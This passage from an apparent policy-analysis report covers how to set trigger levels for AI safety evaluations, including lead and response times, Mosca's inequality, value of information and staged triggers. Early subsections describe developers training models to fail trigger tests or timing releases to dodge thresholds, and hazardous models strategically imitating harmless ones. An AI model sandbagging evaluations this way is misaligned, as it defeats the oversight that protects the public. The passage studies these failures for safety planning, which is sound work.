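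### Developers who aim at the line

Developers can also make a test less informative. A developer that knows which questions feed a trigger could train a model to fail them while leaving the underlying ability intact. It could also time its releases to stay below the trigger's threshold. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own proposed trigger for AI-accelerated research, which fires if a company's models improve at least five times as fast as their past trend over at least three months. The rule divides the gain in a capability score by the time between releases. If the trend is one point a month and a new model gains 15 points in three months, the trigger fires. But if the company waits one more month to release the same model, the rate falls to 3.75 times the trend and the trigger does not fire. Anterola and colleagues suggest outside audits of models before release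 to prevent this.

There is little public evidence that developers do any of this to avoid a safety trigger. A single result just below a threshold, such as 1.97 when the threshold is 2, could be due to manipulation or chance. Outsiders would need many results to see whether they cluster just below the threshold, and no developer has published enough.

A team can manipulate an evaluation without meaning to. Bova and colleagues describe how a team with a tight deadline may dismiss an early warning as a false positive and then design new tests that justify the dismissal. Even if the original test was good, choosing which results to believe makes the team's final estimate less accurate.

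### Which faults a different trigger level can correct

A developer that knows its test has a fault may lower the trigger level to compensate, but how well this works depends on the fault. The next table starts with the better test (d′ of 2.5, trigger level of 0.93) and adds one fault at a time.

| Fault | Loss if the trigger stays at 0.93 | Loss with the best new trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.27 |
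| Every model scores one standard deviation too low | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| Random noise reduces d′ to 1.5 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| 30% of hazardous models score like harmless ones | 0.73 | 0.72 |

If every model scores too low by the same amount, the two bell curves shift together and stay the same distance apart. Lowering the trigger by that amount restores the original hit and false-alarm rates. Testers can therefore partly correct for weak elicitation if they know roughly how much ability they fail to draw out, but only if the underestimate is the same for both groups. If only the hazardous models score one standard deviation too low, d′ falls to 1.5 and even the best trigger has a loss of 0.57.

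Noise widens the score distributions of both dangerous and safe models, so they overlap more. Moving the trigger then trades misses for false alarms without reducing the overlap. Repeating the test can help if the noise is independent between runs. Averaging four runs would raise d′ from 1.5 to about 2.1 and lower the loss to 0.38, but the developer would have to weigh that gain against the delay from the extra runs.

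The underestimate in Bova and colleagues' model combines a steady bias with noise. Their weak tests' estimates are two units too low on average, but lowering the trigger by two units gives only a 63% chance of an alarm by the time an AI model reaches the hazard level. A 90% chance requires a trigger 4.6 units below the hazard level, nearly half the scale, which would make many alarms very early. With the strong tests, a trigger 1.15 units below the hazard level would be enough for a 90% chance.

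Strategic behaviour is harder to correct because it removes the difference the test is supposed to detect. If a hazardous model imitates a harmless one perfectly, any trigger low enough to catch it also fires on the harmless models it resembles. In the table, moving the trigger recovers almost nothing. If 45% or more of hazardous models could imitate harmless ones this way, even a model with the lowest score would be suspect enough to justify a response, so the best trigger would fire on every model. Repeating the test would not help, because the model could perform the same way each time. The developer would need evidence that is harder for the model to control, or safeguards that do not depend on the score.

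## How response time moves the trigger

The calculations so far treat safeguards as if they worked the moment the trigger fired. Most take months to build, so a trigger must also fire early enough. The simplest condition is:

lead time ≥ response time

Otherwise the developer has to hold the model back or leave the public exposed.

### Replacing the internet's cryptography

Cryptographers have used a version of this condition for about a decade. A powerful enough quantum computer would break the public-key methods that protect most online connections, and replacing those methods everywhere takes years. Mosca (2015) argued in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* that organisations must replace them before such a computer exists, and sooner still if their data has to stay secret for a long time, because an adversary can record encrypted messages today and read them once it has the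 computer.

Shaw (2026), in *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration*, gives the rule known as Mosca's inequality. An organisation needs to act if:

X + Y > Z

Here X is the number of years the data must stay secret, Y is the number of years the replacement takes (the response time), and Z is the number of years until the quantum computer arrives (the lead time). The replacement must be finished X years before the computer arrives. Suppose a hospital must keep records secret for 20 years, needs three years to replace its encryption, and expects the quantum computer in 15 years. X and Y add up to 23 years, eight more than Z, so the hospital should have started eight years ago.

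Nobody knows Z. In a 2025 survey that Shaw uses, 26 experts put the chance of such a computer at 28–49% within 10 years and 51–70% within 15. A curve through the higher figures reaches 50% at 10.2 years, and one through the lower figures reaches it at 14.8. An organisation whose X and Y add up to 12 years should act now on the first estimate but can wait on the second.

Shaw therefore replaces the yes-or-no rule with an estimate of what each year of delay costs. In an example modelled on a national identity system, some registration data must stay secret for 50 years. Each year of delay adds about $800,000 of expected loss from later decryption, compared with $10,000 a year from ordinary hacking. Shaw based the assumed inputs on public documents, so the amounts are only illustrative. Across the four systems in the paper, the arrival date accounted for 3–17% of the uncertainty in the quantum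 cost, while the value of the data and how quickly new data came in accounted for 73–91%. This means a better forecast of when a danger will arrive isn't always the most useful thing to learn.

Once thieves have a model's weights, or the developer has published them, better prompts and tools may draw out abilities that nobody could use at first. Protection for the weights therefore has to be in place earlier than filters on a product, which only have to work once the product can do harm.

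In December 2026, the expected lead time changed suddenly. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards. Even so, both companies moved up their own switch to those standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had also urged operators of national security systems to switch faster (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

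Forecasts of Z had been about quantum computers, but this danger came from AI models that can find mathematical flaws, so a trigger based only on progress in quantum computing would not have fired. Outsiders still can't calculate the new lead time, because the companies have not said which methods are weak. It depends partly on how soon someone else finds the same flaws, and the companies point out that American labs are not the only ones looking.

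The case also shows that response times can shrink. Two companies that had planned to take several years now expect to finish in less than seven months. Their original schedule probably reflected the priority they gave the work rather than how fast they could do it. A trigger based on an unhurried schedule will fire earlier than necessary, though a crash programme costs more and leaves less time to catch mistakes.

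Urgency can shorten a response only so far. The NSA warned that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later, according to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Responding would then take as long as replacing the equipment. The agency also wants operators to build "crypto-agility", the ability to swap one cryptographic method for another quickly. Operators can build this ability before anyone knows which method will fail, and it shortens their response when one does.

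A partial safeguard that adds little overhead can also make timing matter less. Some connections combine an older cryptographic method with a post-quantum one, so an attacker has to break both. Gupta and Rana (2026) calculate in *GAUGE* that one such combination makes a successful break 20 times less likely and adds 2.3 kilobytes to the exchange that opens a connection.

### A margin for uncertain arrival

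Suppose a developer's forecast of when the hazard will arrive has errors that follow a bell curve. If the alarm comes exactly one response time before the expected date, the safeguards will be late half the time. How much earlier it should come depends on how bad it is to be late.

Let each month late cost 20 times as much as each month early. This resembles the loss ratio of 20 in the running example, but it compares months of delay, not a whole miss with a whole false alarm. Moving the alarm one month earlier saves 20 units if the safeguards would have been late and costs one unit if they would have been early. At the best point, these balance:

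20 × (chance of being late) = 1 × (chance of being early)

The chance of being late is then 1/21, or 4.8%. On a bell curve, 4.8% of cases lie more than 1.67 standard deviations below the average, so the trigger should be where:

expected lead time = response time + 1.67 × spread

The spread is the standard deviation of the forecast's errors. If the arrival date is certain, the spread is zero and the expected lead time equals the response time. With a nine-month response, the alarm should come 15.7 months before the expected arrival if the spread is four months, and 22.3 months before if the spread is eight months.

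To convert months into a trigger level, the developer needs to know how fast the indicator is rising. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, can serve as a stand-in, though it measures general ability and not any particular hazard. Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes it, reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that pace, the trigger should be set about 18 points below the hazard level with the narrower spread and about 26 points below with the wider one.

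The table shows the results of different choices when the response takes nine months. A cost of 1 is the cost of being one month early, and bold marks the lowest cost for each spread.

| Expected lead time | Points below the hazard level | Chance of being late (spread of 4 months) | Expected cost (spread of 4 months) | Chance of being late (spread of 8 months) | Expected cost (spread of 8 months) |
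|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 10.5 | 50% | 33.5 | 50% | 67.0 |
| 12 months | 14 | 23% | 14.0 | 35% | 43.2 |
| 15.7 months | 18 | 4.8% | **8.3** | 20% | 25.7 |
| 18 months | 21 | 1.2% | 9.4 | 13% | 20.0 |
| 22.3 months | 26 | under 0.1% | 13.4 | 4.8% | **16.7** |

A developer that plans for the exact response time, with no margin, incurs four times the minimum cost. Underestimating the spread also adds more cost than overestimating it. Assuming a spread of four months when it is actually eight adds 9.0 units, while assuming eight when it is actually four adds 5.0.

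A fixed spread is a simplification, because forecasts usually get worse the further ahead they look. If the spread is instead a quarter of the expected lead time, keeping the chance of being late at 4.8% requires an expected lead time of 15.4 months. If the spread is half the expected lead time, the requirement rises to 54 months, and if the spread is more than about 60%, no lead time is long enough. A developer with forecasts that poor would do better to speed up its response. Cutting the response from nine months to three would reduce the required lead time from 54 months to 18.

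The indicator's pace can also change. If the index began rising 28 points a year, an 18-point margin would last less than eight months, which is less time than the response takes.

Gaps between tests also use up some of the margin. A model may pass the trigger level just after one test, and the developer won't notice until the next. With tests every three months, the safe course is to add three months to the lead time, which raises the margin from 18 points to about 22. Anthropic's original policy allowed for this gap, with tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute and a sixfold buffer. A model just below the trigger level at one test would still be below the hazard level at the next, but only by a factor of 1.5.

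### Earlier signs are weaker

The placement formula assumes the alarm is equally reliable whenever it comes. In practice, a model far from the hazard level shows fewer signs of danger, and the signs it does show are common among models that will never become hazardous. The next table therefore compares three tests that give warnings at different times.

This example again uses invented numbers: a base rate of 10%, a loss ratio of 20 and a nine-month response. If the response starts late, its net benefit shrinks in proportion, so a three-month lead gives a third of the full benefit. Each test uses its own best trigger level under the likelihood-ratio rule.

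| Lead time | Discriminability (d′) | Share of benefit kept | Trigger level | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.2 | One third | 1.24 | 83% | 11% | 1.54 |
| **9 months** | **1.5** | **All** | **0.22** | **90%** | **41%** | **0.57** |
| 18 months | 0.8 | All | −0.60 | 92% | 73% | 0.81 |

A noisy warning that comes in time can be much more useful than an accurate one that comes too late. The three-month test is the most accurate, but it has by far the largest loss because each hit prevents only 6.7 of the 20 units at stake. Even a perfect test with three months' lead would have a loss of 1.33, while the developer could use no test, start safeguards for every model early enough, and have a loss of only 0.90.

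The earliest warning is not the best either. The 18-month test catches slightly more hazards than the nine-month test, but it fires on nearly three-quarters of harmless models. The table also makes the 18-month test look better than it is, because it leaves out the cost of having safeguards ready nine months before anyone needs them.

A faster response would reverse the ranking. If safeguards took three months, the three-month test would keep its full benefit and have a loss of 0.35, the lowest of all. Its loss is lower than the nine-month test's whenever the response takes less than about 3.4 months, so preparing safeguards in advance lets a developer wait for better evidence.

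Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, proposes that developers get earlier warnings by testing for "precursory capabilities", smaller skills that a model must have before it can do the dangerous thing. If a skill is necessary and the test for it is reliable, a trigger based on it never misses a dangerous model, but it also fires on every harmless model that has the skill. In the running example, it would still beat the nine-month test if fewer than about 63% of harmless models had the skill.

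It is hard to know which skills are necessary. Pistillo acknowledges that experts may disagree and that AI may advance faster than they can revise the list. A model might also become dangerous without a skill on the list, and the trigger would then miss it.

Coastal planners have already had to choose between early and timely signs of rising seas. In *Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea-level rise*, Stephens, Bell and Lawrence (2018) designed warnings for the New Zealand coast that rely on milder floods, because severe ones are too rare to show a trend. The outcome to avoid is five floods in ten years that reach a level which now has a 1% chance of occurring each year. The trigger is five floods in ten years that reach the 5% level, and an earlier signal uses the 18% level.

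Stephens and colleagues were 80% confident that the signal would come before the harmful threshold, but only 50% confident that the trigger would. By the placement formula, a 50% chance of being late is best only if being a month late is no worse than being a month early, and that calculation allows no time to build a sea wall or move a community. The signal partly makes up for this because planning and talks with residents begin then, leaving less to do when the trigger fires. Starting earlier also raises the risk of acting too soon, which the researchers found hard to avoid.

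### Safety margins in company and European rules

Google sets its alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than the critical levels and calls the gap a safety buffer. The buffer allows for progress between tests, but its definition does not link its size to how long safeguards take to put in place, and Google gives no figure for it. If the buffer no longer seems right, Google may test more often or move the alert thresholds, including after an alarm.

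Google also says that it may wait until a model reaches a critical level before choosing specific safeguards. This lets it respond to current threats, but designing the safeguards then adds to the response time. A short buffer does less damage if the developer is willing to delay release, and Google's policy is to release a model that has reached a critical level only after a review finds the remaining risk acceptable. Security is more urgent because thieves can steal a model's weights before release.

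Developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to include a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for later gains in capability, tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability, and safeguards that attackers get around. The code doesn't specify the size of the margin. According to Pistillo, an early draft also called for estimates of when risks would arise, for instance as probability distributions. A developer needs such an estimate to work out the spread in the placement formula.

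Company frameworks seldom supply the other inputs either. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most promised to develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance. These scores measure written commitments, so a company may be better prepared than its framework suggests. The paper also argues that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly.

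OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement, which it calls "Critical", has drawn criticism for firing too late. A model reaches it by doing AI research better than the best human scientists, or by helping OpenAI make progress about five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. OpenAI does not define "several". If it means six months, the company would have made 30 months of progress at the 2024 pace before the threshold fired. If safeguards then took nine months to prepare and research continued at the faster pace, the company would make another 45 months' worth in that time.

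Faster research also shortens the lead time of every other trigger. At five times the usual pace, the 18-point margin that gave 15.7 months of lead time would give about three.

In OpenAI's defence, its framework has a lower threshold, High, that should fire first. The framework also calls for development to halt at the Critical level until suitable safeguards exist, and a halt takes effect much faster than new safeguards do. That answers the objection about the response but not the one about the 30 months of progress before the alarm.

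A lower threshold would help, and Anthropic has used a twofold speed-up instead of a fivefold one. Six months at twice the old pace amounts to 12 months of progress. But the earlier warning is again weaker, because a twofold speed-up is harder to tell from ordinary variation. Epoch AI's estimate of how long training methods take to double in efficiency has a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The upper end is about three times the lower, even though researchers have measured this trend unusually well.

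### How long responses take

There is little public evidence on how long AI safeguards take to put in place, so most available figures come from other kinds of response, such as security upgrades. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) estimates that replacing cryptography takes from a few months to two years for cloud-based payment systems, but 10 to more than 20 years for industrial and embedded equipment. These engineering estimates suggest that a single deadline for every sector would be too late for some and needlessly early for others.

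Getting people to agree can take longer than the technical work. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) models how the cryptocurrencies Bitcoin and Ethereum could move to quantum-resistant methods. If they start in 2026, they would finish between about 2029 and 2031, well before a quantum computer that arrives in 2035. In the scenarios tested, the danger came from delaying the start until about 2033, which the paper attributes to paralysis in the networks' decision-making. The paper dates from June and covers only quantum computers, so its margin does not allow for the weaknesses announced in December.

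Written rules are slow too. Pistillo reports that an international standard from ISO usually takes about three years. At its recent pace, the Epoch index would rise about 42 points in that time. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply more than four years later, in August 2025. New York enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025, but it does not take effect until January 2027.

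Companies can move faster on their own. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. They gave themselves nine months just to write the policies, before building any safeguards the policies might require.

If a response depends on new legislation, a trigger tied to the hazard level is almost certain to fire too late. Legislators can shorten the wait by passing the law in advance and leaving only its activation to the trigger. The response time is then the time regulators and companies need to carry out the law.

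### How fast indicators move

Scores on some indicators can rise from near zero to high within one response time. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, which tests reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments. Leading models scored under 1% at launch. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 70% on the standard setup. A developer that began a nine-month response at the first sign of progress would not have finished by then. ARC-AGI-3 does not measure a hazard, but scores on a test of dangerous skills could rise just as quickly.

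Scores like these make lead time hard to estimate, because a test that no model can pass doesn't show how close the models are to passing it. An indicator that rises steadily, such as the Epoch index, is better for estimating lead time, even if it is less closely related to the danger. A developer could use the steady indicator to decide when to prepare and the specific test to decide which safeguards a model needs.

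If an indicator grows exponentially, the trigger has to be set surprisingly low. Suppose the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured in human working time, doubles every three and a half months. It would double about four and a half times during a lead time of 15.7 months, so the trigger should be set at about 1/22 of the hazard level. If the danger began with tasks that take a person two months, the trigger would have to fire when models could do tasks of about two working days, which many people would consider absurdly early.

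### Simulating a trigger before adopting it

A developer rarely has enough past alarms to calculate hit and false-alarm rates from experience. In *Assessing the Capacity of Adaptive Policy Pathways to Adapt on Time*, Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans (2019) instead calculate them by simulation for flood defences in the Netherlands. One indicator is the ten-year average rate of sea-level rise, with a possible trigger level of 10 millimetres a year.

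The analyst first runs a model of the system through many possible futures to find the conditions under which the present policy stops working. The analyst then simulates many noisy indicator readings under today's conditions and many more under the failing conditions. For each possible trigger level, the analyst calculates the share of readings in each set that exceed it. The share under today's conditions is the false-alarm rate. The share under the failing conditions is the hit rate, and the remaining readings in that set are misses. A graph of the false-alarm and miss rates against the trigger level shows whether any level keeps both acceptably low.

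A second graph shows each error rate multiplied by its cost. In an idealised example, acting needlessly costs $1 million and failing to act costs $2 million. The best trigger level is where the total cost is lowest, and the value of monitoring is the gap between that lowest total and the cost of always acting. The example adds the two costs without a base rate, as though both conditions were equally likely, so an AI developer would first have to weight them by the base rate. In the running example, where the base rate is 10%, the same gap is 0.90 − 0.57, or 0.33 units per model.

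For AI, each simulated future could have its own pace of progress, testing dates, test errors and response time. The developer would try each trigger level in thousands of these futures and record how often the safeguards were late and by how much. Unlike the placement formula, this would account for a changing pace and a spread that grows with distance. The results would still depend on which futures the analyst thought to include. If capability rose smoothly in all of them, the simulation would not show how a sudden jump affects the lead time.

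Raso and colleagues regard the choice of indicator as mostly technical but the choice of trigger level as partly political, because different groups bear the costs of the two kinds of error. They suggest drawing a separate graph of costs for each group. A developer's costs would probably be lowest at a higher trigger level than the public's, for the reasons given earlier, and publishing both graphs would show how far apart the two levels are.

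Sometimes no trigger level keeps both missed hazards and false alarms low. In that case, Raso and colleagues advise looking for a better indicator or, if there isn't one, taking a fixed precaution that does not depend on an alarm. For an AI developer, that could mean building the safeguards into every model from the start.

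## Whether to act now or gather more evidence

When a trigger fires, the developer can respond at once or run another test first. Another test may prevent an unnecessary response, but it delays the safeguards if the model is dangerous. The value of information is the amount by which seeing further evidence before deciding reduces expected loss. It equals the lowest expected loss without the evidence minus the lowest expected loss with it.

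Without any test, the best policy in the running example is to add safeguards to every model. The expected loss is then 0.90 per model, where 1 is the cost of one false alarm. Perfect knowledge would cut the loss to zero, so no test can be worth more than 0.90. The existing test, with a d′ of 1.5, cuts the loss to 0.57, so it is worth 0.33. A better test, with a d′ of 2.5, would cut it to 0.27, a further gain of 0.30. The developer could therefore spend up to 30% of the cost of a false alarm on giving each model the better test instead of the existing one.

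### What waiting costs

These figures assume that the evidence arrives instantly. Suppose instead that the response takes nine months, the hazard is nine months away, and each month of waiting loses a ninth of the response's benefit. For every hazardous model that the better test catches, a month's wait then costs 20/9, or 2.2 units. One model in ten is hazardous and the test catches 94% of those, so:

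expected loss after waiting = 0.27 + 0.21 × months of waiting

After a wait of about 1.4 months, the expected loss is back to 0.57, which cancels the benefit of the better test. Even perfect knowledge would not justify waiting more than 2.6 months. If the hazard were a year away, the first three months of waiting would add no expected loss, because the response would still finish in time.

The average hides large differences between models. Suppose the developer keeps the first test and adds an independent follow-up with a d′ of 2, for a combined d′ of 2.5. The table shows the value of the follow-up, relative to responding at once, for a model that has already set off the trigger.

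| Score on the first test | Probability of the hazard | Saving from the follow-up | Cost of a month's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 4.8% | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| 1.16 | 17% | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 3.00 | 76% | 0.02 | 1.70 |

In general, the developer should wait for more evidence only if it could change the decision and will arrive before the loss from delay exceeds what the evidence saves. A model that only just reaches the trigger level is a good candidate for more testing, because the result could easily change the decision and the model is probably harmless. At a score of 3, almost no follow-up result would lead the developer to leave the safeguards off, so the loss from delay is about 100 times what the evidence saves. If the follow-up takes one month, the developer should respond at once when the probability of the hazard exceeds 17%. If it takes three months, that limit falls to about 9%.

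Below the trigger level, the developer would release the model without safeguards anyway, so the only added expense of further testing is the test itself. A developer can also hold a model back while testing it. The public then bears no extra risk from its release, but the developer loses revenue and users miss out on the model's benefits during the wait.

### Option value in both directions

An irreversible decision leaves no chance to use evidence that arrives later. The idea that this makes waiting more valuable goes back to *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974). *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) describes their argument in terms of a society deciding whether to develop a piece of land irreversibly, when information about the consequences will arrive over time whether or not the land is developed. Recognising this strengthens the case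 for postponing development. The OECD defines the extra value of waiting, called quasi-option value, as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

Publishing a model's weights is such a commitment. Suppose there is a 4% chance that a model is hazardous and the loss ratio is 20. Publishing has an expected loss of 0.80 and never publishing has an expected loss of 0.96, so a developer that expects to learn nothing more should publish. Now suppose a conclusive test will finish in three months, and the loss from holding back a harmless model until then is a quarter of the loss from a full false alarm. Waiting for the test has an expected loss of only 0.24. The option to decide later is therefore worth 0.80 before subtracting the expected loss from delay, and 0.56 after.

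In this example, the option is worth exactly as much as perfect information. It could not be worth more, because option value never exceeds the value of information in the decision as a whole (Hanemann 1989, *Information and the concept of option value*). Some of Hanemann's conclusions need changing when partial development is possible. For AI, a developer could give access only to vetted customers, which preserves much of the option because the developer can withdraw that access.

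A response can be irreversible too. The OECD points out that policy costs can be as hard to recover as lost benefits, such as when a policy requires equipment that has only one use. A ban on a type of AI model might break up research teams that would be hard to reassemble, or create an agency and an industry with an interest in keeping the ban.

Suppose a hazard has a 10% probability and is nine months away, the response takes nine months, and a conclusive test is due in three. Starting a response now that the developer can never undo has an expected loss of 0.90. Waiting for the test is better, with an expected loss of 0.67, even though it loses a third of the benefit if the hazard is real. But if the developer can start the response now and lift it after three months at a quarter of the full cost, the expected loss of acting now falls to 0.23. Making a response easy to undo can therefore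 justify acting earlier, and legislators can do this by, for example, setting an automatic expiry date.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Whether delay is worthwhile also depends on where the evidence comes from. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that it comes from the passage of time. In their model, each sector of the economy chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster but may lead to a disaster. If the disaster comes, some sectors that have adopted the new technology cannot switch back. Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever happen. A sector should switch when:

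extra output now > chance that a disaster arrives now × chance of being unable to switch back × loss if that happens

The least dangerous sectors should switch to the new technology first, and the others should follow as confidence grows. In the numerical example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, and a disaster would take an average of 20 years to arrive. Half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and the damage would be one to five times their output. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

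Faster growth lengthens the delay because damage rises with the technology's power. It also means a short delay gives up little of its long-run benefit. If the damage is smaller than the benefit, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

These long periods depend on assumptions that are easy to dispute. The example begins with the new technology no more productive than the old one, so there is nothing to gain from early adoption. If the new technology began 50% more productive, the same equations would give about 29 years in the slower-growth case instead of about 43. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns just as fast if no one uses the technology. They defend this by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread, but they urge caution in interpreting their conclusions.

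Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that harms come to light only through use. The model has two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out during the first period equals the share of possible uses that society has adopted. Full adoption therefore reveals whether AI is harmful, and society can stop using it if it is.

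With the running example's loss ratio, a harmless technology brings a benefit of 1 per period and a harmful one brings a net loss of 20. If society gives the second period 90% of the weight of the first, it should adopt the technology in full when:

21 × probability of harm − 1 < 0.9 × (1 − probability of harm)

The left side is the expected loss in the first period, and the right side is the expected benefit in the second. The highest acceptable probability of harm is 8.7%, compared with 4.8% if there were nothing to learn. Gans also compares learning through use with "lab learning", which needs no adoption. This table shows how each affects first-period adoption, compared with having no way to learn.

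| | Society can reverse adoption | Society cannot reverse adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Learning through use | Faster | Slower if AI looks beneficial; sometimes faster if it looks harmful |
| Learning in the lab | No change | Slower if AI looks beneficial; no change if it looks harmful |

Learning through use makes sense for harms that are limited and visible at first. Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as misinformation and lost jobs, which resemble those of earlier technologies. Learning through use is a poor way to find out whether a model can guide a novice to a biological weapon, because the evidence might be an attack. Gans acknowledges that lab learning depends on the laboratory resembling the world, and that it may miss harms that arise only as many people change their behaviour.

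Evaluations of dangerous capabilities are lab learning, but they do not fit the assumption that time alone brings evidence. Testers can study only models that exist, so they cannot get some of the evidence they need until someone trains the next one. In *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), a firm learns both as time passes and as it scales up the technology, which it cannot later scale down. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it either bears less of the harm or captures more of the gain.

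Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit. This is a hard cap, set at each date to the level the regulator would scale the technology to if it were in charge and had only its own information. The cap changes as the regulator learns. Below it, the firm faces no penalty and can go as fast or as slowly as it likes. If a firm that is keener to scale than the regulator still stays below the cap, it must see a risk or expect useful news, and the regulator gains from its caution. They also prove that, with a finite set of technology levels, this is the only policy that both gives the same guarantee and never gives the regulator reason to abandon it later.

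The hard cap protects against false confidence. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), the worst case is a danger that gives no warning before it does great damage. As long as nothing goes wrong, the firm becomes slightly more optimistic and continues development, even though the regulator would stop if it held the same belief. A tax that rises steadily with development does not prevent this, and the regulator's losses have no limit.

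An ordinary trigger lets development continue until a test finds danger, whereas the cap stops development until the regulator has learned enough to raise it. This difference matters most when tests are likely to miss the danger. But the theorems do not determine how high the cap should be. To set it, the regulator still has to estimate the probability of harm and the losses from a cap that is too high or too low. A regulator that is much too pessimistic would set the cap so low that it holds back a safe technology.

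Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a simpler sequence in which the regulator first decides whether a developer may release an algorithm at once or must test it in a sandbox, and then uses the test results to approve or withdraw it. In their model, this sequence achieves the best outcome for society, while a tax equal to the expected harm does not, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what they believe.

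### When a pause stops being useful

Time can also reduce a danger instead of revealing whether it exists. Gan (a different economist from Gans) calculates what an extra month is worth to the leading lab in the 18-month scenario described earlier, where the chance of losing control of AI is 75% at full speed. The lab spends the month on safety research and then continues along the same path:

value of a month's pause = protection gained in the month × danger still ahead − danger of standing still

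Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of the risks at each moment. A total of 1.386 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. At the start, a month of research removes about 8% of all later hazard, and the current model adds only 0.002 to the total while the lab waits. The month reduces cumulative hazard by 0.117, which lowers the chance of catastrophe by about three percentage points.

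The value then falls and turns negative at month 15.9. By then, the model in use is itself dangerous, and little development remains for new research to make safer. If the lab moves computing power from capability research to safety during the pause, the value starts at 0.255 and stays positive until month 16.7. If the lab instead uses all its computing power to serve customers, the value turns negative at month 14.8.

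A later pause is sometimes better than an early one. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the scenario, and half of early knowledge becomes useless for later models, the best time to start a 12-month pause is month 9.2. Pausing then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for an early pause. The difference is small, and a lab that waits for the ideal month may misjudge it and wait too long.

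No one has measured how productive safety research is, so Gan set that value to match a forecasting group's judgement. If research produced no protection and the lab otherwise followed the same path, a pause would only prolong exposure to the current model. A developer that asks for more time should therefore be able to say which research or tests it will do in that time.

### Staged triggers

A staged trigger starts a low-cost, reversible step at a low level and leaves a costly step for a higher one. This makes sense because the value of information differs greatly between responses to the same hazard. In the earlier example, monitoring cost 2 units, stronger safeguards a further 20 and a halt to training a further 75. The existing test is worth 0.2 units to a developer deciding whether to monitor, 6.6 to one deciding on safeguards and 6.7 to one deciding on a halt. Monitoring costs so little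 compared with the harm it prevents that waiting for a test result is hardly ever worthwhile.

A developer can also start building safeguards on weak evidence, run the one-month follow-up while it builds, and cancel the work if the result is reassuring. If the cost of the response builds up evenly over nine months, a project cancelled after one month costs a ninth as much as a false alarm. The developer should then start building when the probability of the hazard reaches 1.2%, instead of 4.8%, and finish if the combined evidence puts it above 4.2%.

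The table compares this staged policy with three others across 1,000 models, of which 100 are hazardous. Each hazardous model is caught in time, gets its safeguards a month late, or is missed.

| Policy | Hazardous models caught in time | Hazardous models missed | False alarms | Expected loss per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the first test alone | 90 | 10 | 372 | 0.57 |
| Postpone every decision until the follow-up | 0 | 6 | 148 | 0.48 |
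| Act at once on scores above 1.16 and retest the rest | 63 | 5 | 203 | 0.38 |
| Start building on scores above −0.73, retest, then finish or cancel | 94 | 6 | 165 | 0.34 |

The staged policy catches more hazardous models in time than the first test does, with fewer than half the false alarms. But the developer also starts and then cancels work on 524 harmless models, which adds 0.06 to the expected loss. A first step that fires this often is tolerable only if it causes little loss each time. If it required the developer to delay a release, for example, that loss could be far more than a ninth of the loss from a false alarm.

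Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe a similar strategy at Google DeepMind in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They would prepare safeguards before there is clear evidence of dangerous capabilities, on a schedule based on forecasts of when models will gain those capabilities. They also favour safeguards that developers can add quickly to existing training methods, and leave more speculative risks for later research. Preparing for every imaginable danger would take a lot of resources, even if each preparation needed few.

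Staging makes it easy to put off the costly step. A developer that dislikes a result can always ask for another test, and a trial may take so long that newer models overtake the one being studied. The rule should therefore set in advance how long the follow-up may take and what happens if it is late or inconclusive. In the running example, a developer that puts the probability of the hazard at 10% after the first test can justify a one-month follow-up but not a three-month one. If the month ends without a result, the default should be to continue building.

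### The dispute over evidence-based policy

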